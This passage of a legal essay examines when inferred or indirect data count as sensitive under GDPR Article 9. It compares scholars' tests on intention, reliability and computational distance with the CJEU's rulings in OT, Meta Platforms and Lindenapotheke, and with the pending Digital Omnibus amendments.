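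Restrictions on use would forbid particular applications without limiting collection or inference. For example, a law could allow public health monitoring but ban targeted advertising based on inferred illness. Marks would also require independent ethics boards to approve research that infers health from people's data. These boards would include members of vulnerable groups when the research could affect those groups.

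These are preliminary proposals, and each would need a regulator able to enforce it. For the walking app, a ban on using inferred diabetes risk to set premiums would protect even users who never make an access request. Users would still need the right of access to learn what the company had inferred. Legislators would also have to define which inferences the ban covers, and a company would have an incentive to call its diabetes score a measure of "lifestyle".

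## How later scholars and courts have drawn the line

In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed the debate over when ordinary data become sensitive. They found that some commentators, regulators and judges required the controller to intend to learn something sensitive from the data, some required the data to reveal it reliably, and others required both or neither.

### Intention and reliability

Sebastian Schulz, a German commentator on the GDPR, gives the example of a pizzeria that delivers to customers at a drug treatment centre. The address in its order records suggests addiction, but in Schulz's view the records are health data only if the pizzeria intends to infer something about its customers' health. Alexander Schiff similarly argues that surnames and places of birth are sensitive only if the controller wants to infer race from them, even though they may indicate it reliably. Alexander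 Nguyen took the same view of security camera footage that happens to show someone in religious dress.

An intention requirement is attractive because without one the pizzeria might need explicit consent to deliver a pizza. The distance test is less favourable to the pizzeria. Although the order itself is about food, anyone can look up the address, so the inference takes almost no effort. The inference is still uncertain, because a member of the centre's staff could have placed the order.

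Schulz sets a strict standard for reliability. Attending union events doesn't prove that someone is a union member, and watching pornography doesn't prove a sexual preference, so Schulz would treat neither record as sensitive. Schiff asks only for a good indication and thinks that location and browsing history can provide one. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, held in *Egan and Hackett v Parliament* (2012) that working as an assistant to a member of the European Parliament was not enough to reveal a person's political opinions. Wachter and Mittelstadt take this to mean that someone who claims that data are sensitive must substantiate the claim, but need not prove it with certainty.

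Wachter and Mittelstadt reject both conditions, intent and reliability. A postcode can carry information about ethnicity into a lending decision even if nobody at the bank has thought about ethnicity, and the lack of intent does not help the applicant. They also argue that reliability should not matter, because an employer or insurer can treat people differently based on a bad guess. If only reliable inferences counted, a company that guessed its users' illnesses badly would face lighter rules than one that guessed them well. The less accurate company could rely on its legitimate interests, and users would have to discover the inference and object to it.

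That argument is convincing for conclusions a company has already drawn, but much less so for the underlying data. A company can draw a false conclusion about health from anything, including shoe size, so every record about a person would be health data unless the source data had to meet some minimum standard of reliability. The distance test has the same weakness unless it measures the effort needed for a reasonably reliable inference, since a careless guess takes no effort.

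### Quinn and Malgieri's two-step test

Under Schulz's purpose-based approach, whether data are sensitive depends on the controller's aims. Quinn and Malgieri find serious faults in both this approach and the context-based one they see in the GDPR.

Under a purpose-based definition, a company can declare a harmless purpose. To check the claim, a regulator would have to examine the company's business and what it stands to gain, which brings back much of the objective analysis the definition was meant to avoid. Even an honest company may handle data carelessly and let others infer health information from it. Purposes also change. The GDPR allows some new uses compatible with the original one, and researchers may not know their exact purpose when they start. The same records could therefore move in and out of Article 9 as plans developed.

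Quinn and Malgieri worry mainly that context-based definitions will cause inflation, in which nearly all personal data eventually qualify as sensitive. Controllers would then carry out impact assessments so routinely that they became box-ticking, perhaps with software filling in much of the form. Quinn and Malgieri suspect that inflation has already helped to soften the consent rules for health data. They offer no measurements to support this, and they say the growth of online health care also pushed lawmakers to stop requiring a signed consent form.

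Expanding the category of sensitive data too far could also create a problem under human rights law. Quinn and Malgieri read *Z v Finland* (1997), a European Court of Human Rights judgment on medical confidentiality, as requiring specific rules for sensitive data on top of general data protection. If nearly all data were sensitive, those specific rules would apply so widely that they would in effect be general rules.

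They also worry about circumvention, in which a company avoids sensitive data by using a proxy. In one of their hypothetical examples, a retailer discovers that owners of yellow cars are more likely to buy products popular among gay customers, so it can advertise to those owners without recording anyone's sexual orientation. The correlation is too weak to show anything about a particular driver, so the retailer can argue that the data are not sensitive even in context. Yet the advertising may affect people in much the same way as advertising based on sensitive data would.

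Their solution is a test with two steps:

1. Does the controller intend to use the data to reach sensitive conclusions, now or in the future? The evidence includes who the controller is, its stated aims, its usual practices and its commercial motives. If the answer is yes, the data are sensitive.
2. If not, is it reasonably foreseeable that the data could reveal something sensitive, or allow someone to infer it, in a given context? If so, the data are sensitive regardless of the controller's aims.

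At step one, a company has the relevant intention if it keeps records of behaviour in the hope that some future method will reveal its users' health. For step two, Quinn and Malgieri want more than a remote theoretical possibility of revealing sensitive information, but the information need not be immediately obvious. They find some support in Article 9(2) for considering purpose, since its exceptions for research and public health depend on why the controller processes the data.

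Quinn and Malgieri still use the two variables from 2017 to explain why so much data can now reveal health. At step two, they ask controllers to consider the computing power, algorithms and complementary data available. They also add reasonable foreseeability to the earlier approach as a legal threshold.

The larger change in Malgieri's position concerns intention. In the 2017 abstract, the controller's investment and efforts affect the distance, but its aims are not a separate ground for calling data sensitive. By 2022, the controller's aim can be enough to make data sensitive. On this view, a start-up that sets out to predict diabetes from step counts is processing health data from the first day, even if its model turns out to be useless. The same step counts might be too far from health to qualify if judged by distance alone.

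The new test does less to curb the inflation of sensitive data than Quinn and Malgieri suggest. Since either intention or foreseeability is sufficient, considering intention can only add to the data that count as sensitive. Any reduction must come from the foreseeability threshold, which would work equally well without the intention step. Intention is more useful against hoarding and deliberate proxies, but it will miss some proxies. A retailer could train a model to predict sales and end up targeting gay customers without anyone intending to find out who was gay. Wachter and Mittelstadt's objection about the innocent bank applies here too.

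### Citations of the 2017 article

Quinn and Malgieri cite *Sensitive-by-distance* in at least six notes. They use it as the source of the two variables and for the difficulty of deciding how much data must reveal before they count as health data. Elsewhere they cite it for the need to consider datasets in combination and the tools available to analyse them. (Anyone following up the references should use the later notes, because the first gives the wrong volume and page.)

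These citations show how the idea developed, but they are weak evidence of its wider influence because Malgieri co-wrote both works. Wachter and Mittelstadt's discussion of intention and reliability covers many of the same issues as the 2017 article, but its notes cite Schulz, Schiff, Nguyen and the Working Party instead.

### Solove's case against sensitive categories

Solove has a similar worry that the category of sensitive data will grow too broad, and he proposes regulating data according to harm and risk. He argues that no coherent theory explains which data count as sensitive. Article 9 covers trade union membership, for example, but not a person's finances or location. He also argues that many categories have blurred boundaries, that companies can easily substitute proxies, and that nearly all data are sensitive if the category includes any data that allow a sensitive inference. Most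 organisations would then already be breaking the law.

Solove argues that the danger comes from what people do with data, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the nature of the data. A regulator could therefore stop the pizzeria from selling an insurer a list of customers at the treatment centre without deciding whether their address is health data. Computational distance would still help estimate how easily a leak or sale could reveal information about someone's health, but it would no longer determine which rules applied.

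Quinn and Malgieri's reading of *Z v Finland* poses a problem for this proposal in Europe. If they are right, a general duty to avoid harm would probably not be enough. A law based on risk would still need specific safeguards for uses that reveal information about people's health, and lawmakers would have to define those uses.

### Three rulings from the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has addressed indirect information in three Grand Chamber judgments since 2022. Its reasoning on sensitive data in these judgments relies on the wording and aims of the legislation, its own earlier judgments and the opinions of its Advocates General, who advise the judges. That reasoning does not cite Malgieri and Comandé, but the rulings can still be compared with the distance test.

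In *OT* (2022), the CJEU considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of bodies receiving public funds to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not inherently sensitive. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation amounts to processing special categories of data.

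The judges accepted that "concerning", the word Article 9 uses for health and sexual orientation, seems to imply a more direct link than "revealing". But they refused to treat the categories differently, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". Their ruling, in a case about sexual orientation, therefore also settled that health data include information that reveals health indirectly.

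Malgieri and Comandé's approach leads to the same result. A partner's name has low intrinsic sensitiveness, but its distance from sensitive data is small because the inference takes one step. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that removing the sensitive fields from a database may no longer be enough. Controllers also have to check for proxies and inferences, which are especially hard to eliminate from machine learning systems.

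In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the CJEU examined how Facebook's operator collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their accounts. Some of those sites related to matters such as health or sexual orientation. The Court held that the ban in Article 9 applies if the processing can reveal sensitive information about the user or someone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company isn't trying to obtain it.

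This rules out Schulz's intention requirement. It is compatible with Quinn and Malgieri's second step but gives little support to their first, since the Court looks at what the data can reveal rather than what the company hopes to find. A start-up that fails to predict diabetes from step counts may therefore fall outside Article 9 until it produces a score.

The Court left it to the German court to decide whether the browsing data, alone or linked to Facebook accounts, "actually allow" such information to be revealed. Linking has the same role here as accessory data in the distance test. The phrase "actually allow" also suggests that a remote possibility is not enough, which would leave some room for judging reliability.

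The judgment may, however, worsen the inflation of the sensitive data category. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Assessing each field separately therefore helps a controller only if it can also keep the fields apart when it collects them.

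The CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), usually called *Lindenapotheke* after the pharmacy involved, is the ruling that deals directly with health. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell medicines that are restricted to pharmacies but need no prescription. A competing pharmacist sued, arguing that the seller needed customers' consent to process health data. The orders included names, delivery addresses and product details. The German court was unsure whether this information could be health data when a customer might be buying for somebody else.

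The Court held that customers' orders for medicines are health data. It is enough that the data can reveal a person's health status through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction", and an order links a named person to a medicine and so to the conditions it treats. The orders qualify even if the medicines are intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability, and not with absolute certainty". If the medicine is for a relative whom the pharmacy can identify, the order may reveal that person's health instead. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the Court departed from its Advocate General's opinion.

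Under the distance test, these orders would also be close to health, since a medicine's uses are printed on its packet. But the Court did not ask how much effort the deduction takes, what it costs or who can make it. It also refused to distinguish between types of medicine, whereas a controller using the distance test might place a cold remedy further from any serious condition than a drug with a single use.

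Taken literally, "capable of revealing" could cover almost any data, given enough computing power, but in *OT* and *Lindenapotheke* a person could make the deduction by reading the record. The Court has not said in these rulings how its test applies to a statistical model trained on thousands of people, or what probability is too low to count as "a certain degree of probability". In the walking app example, the combined model's 55% would probably be enough. If the rise from 8% to 12% with step counts alone were also enough, a date of birth would often be health data too, because the risk of many diseases rises with age. The better reading is that such a small change does not "actually allow" a conclusion about anyone's health, but a controller can't be sure that a court would agree.

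In the same judgment, the Court also held that the GDPR does not prevent national law from letting competitors sue over infringements. Where national law allows this, a fitness company that wrongly treats its step counts as ordinary data may face a claim from a competitor as well as from a user or regulator.

For simple deductions, then, a controller should follow the rulings and assume Article 9 applies. The distance test is more useful for inferences that require a model, outside data or specialist knowledge, where the Court has given much less guidance.

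### The proposed amendment to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission considered reversing much of this case law. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, limited the special categories to data that "directly revealed" sensitive information. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Ruth Boardman of Bird & Bird, who assessed this as a step back from *Lindenapotheke*. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gave visits to a health clinic as an example of a pattern that would lose its protection. Under this wording, whether Article 9 applied would have depended largely on intrinsic sensitiveness, and computational distance would no longer have mattered.

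The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal on 19 November. The final version leaves the definition of special categories alone (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities that succeeded the Working Party, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

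The proposal would still loosen Article 9's limits on processing special categories of data in connection with developing and deploying AI, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. Step counts that are close to health would therefore remain health data, but a company might have more freedom to use them in an AI system. This change is separate from the amendment to the EU's AI Act in force since July 2026.

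The GDPR changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that the Council would seek, in negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission, to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), described the Council's position as weakening data protection and expected it to be controversial. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). Until a new text takes effect, controllers have to apply Article 9 as the Court interpreted it in *Lindenapotheke*.
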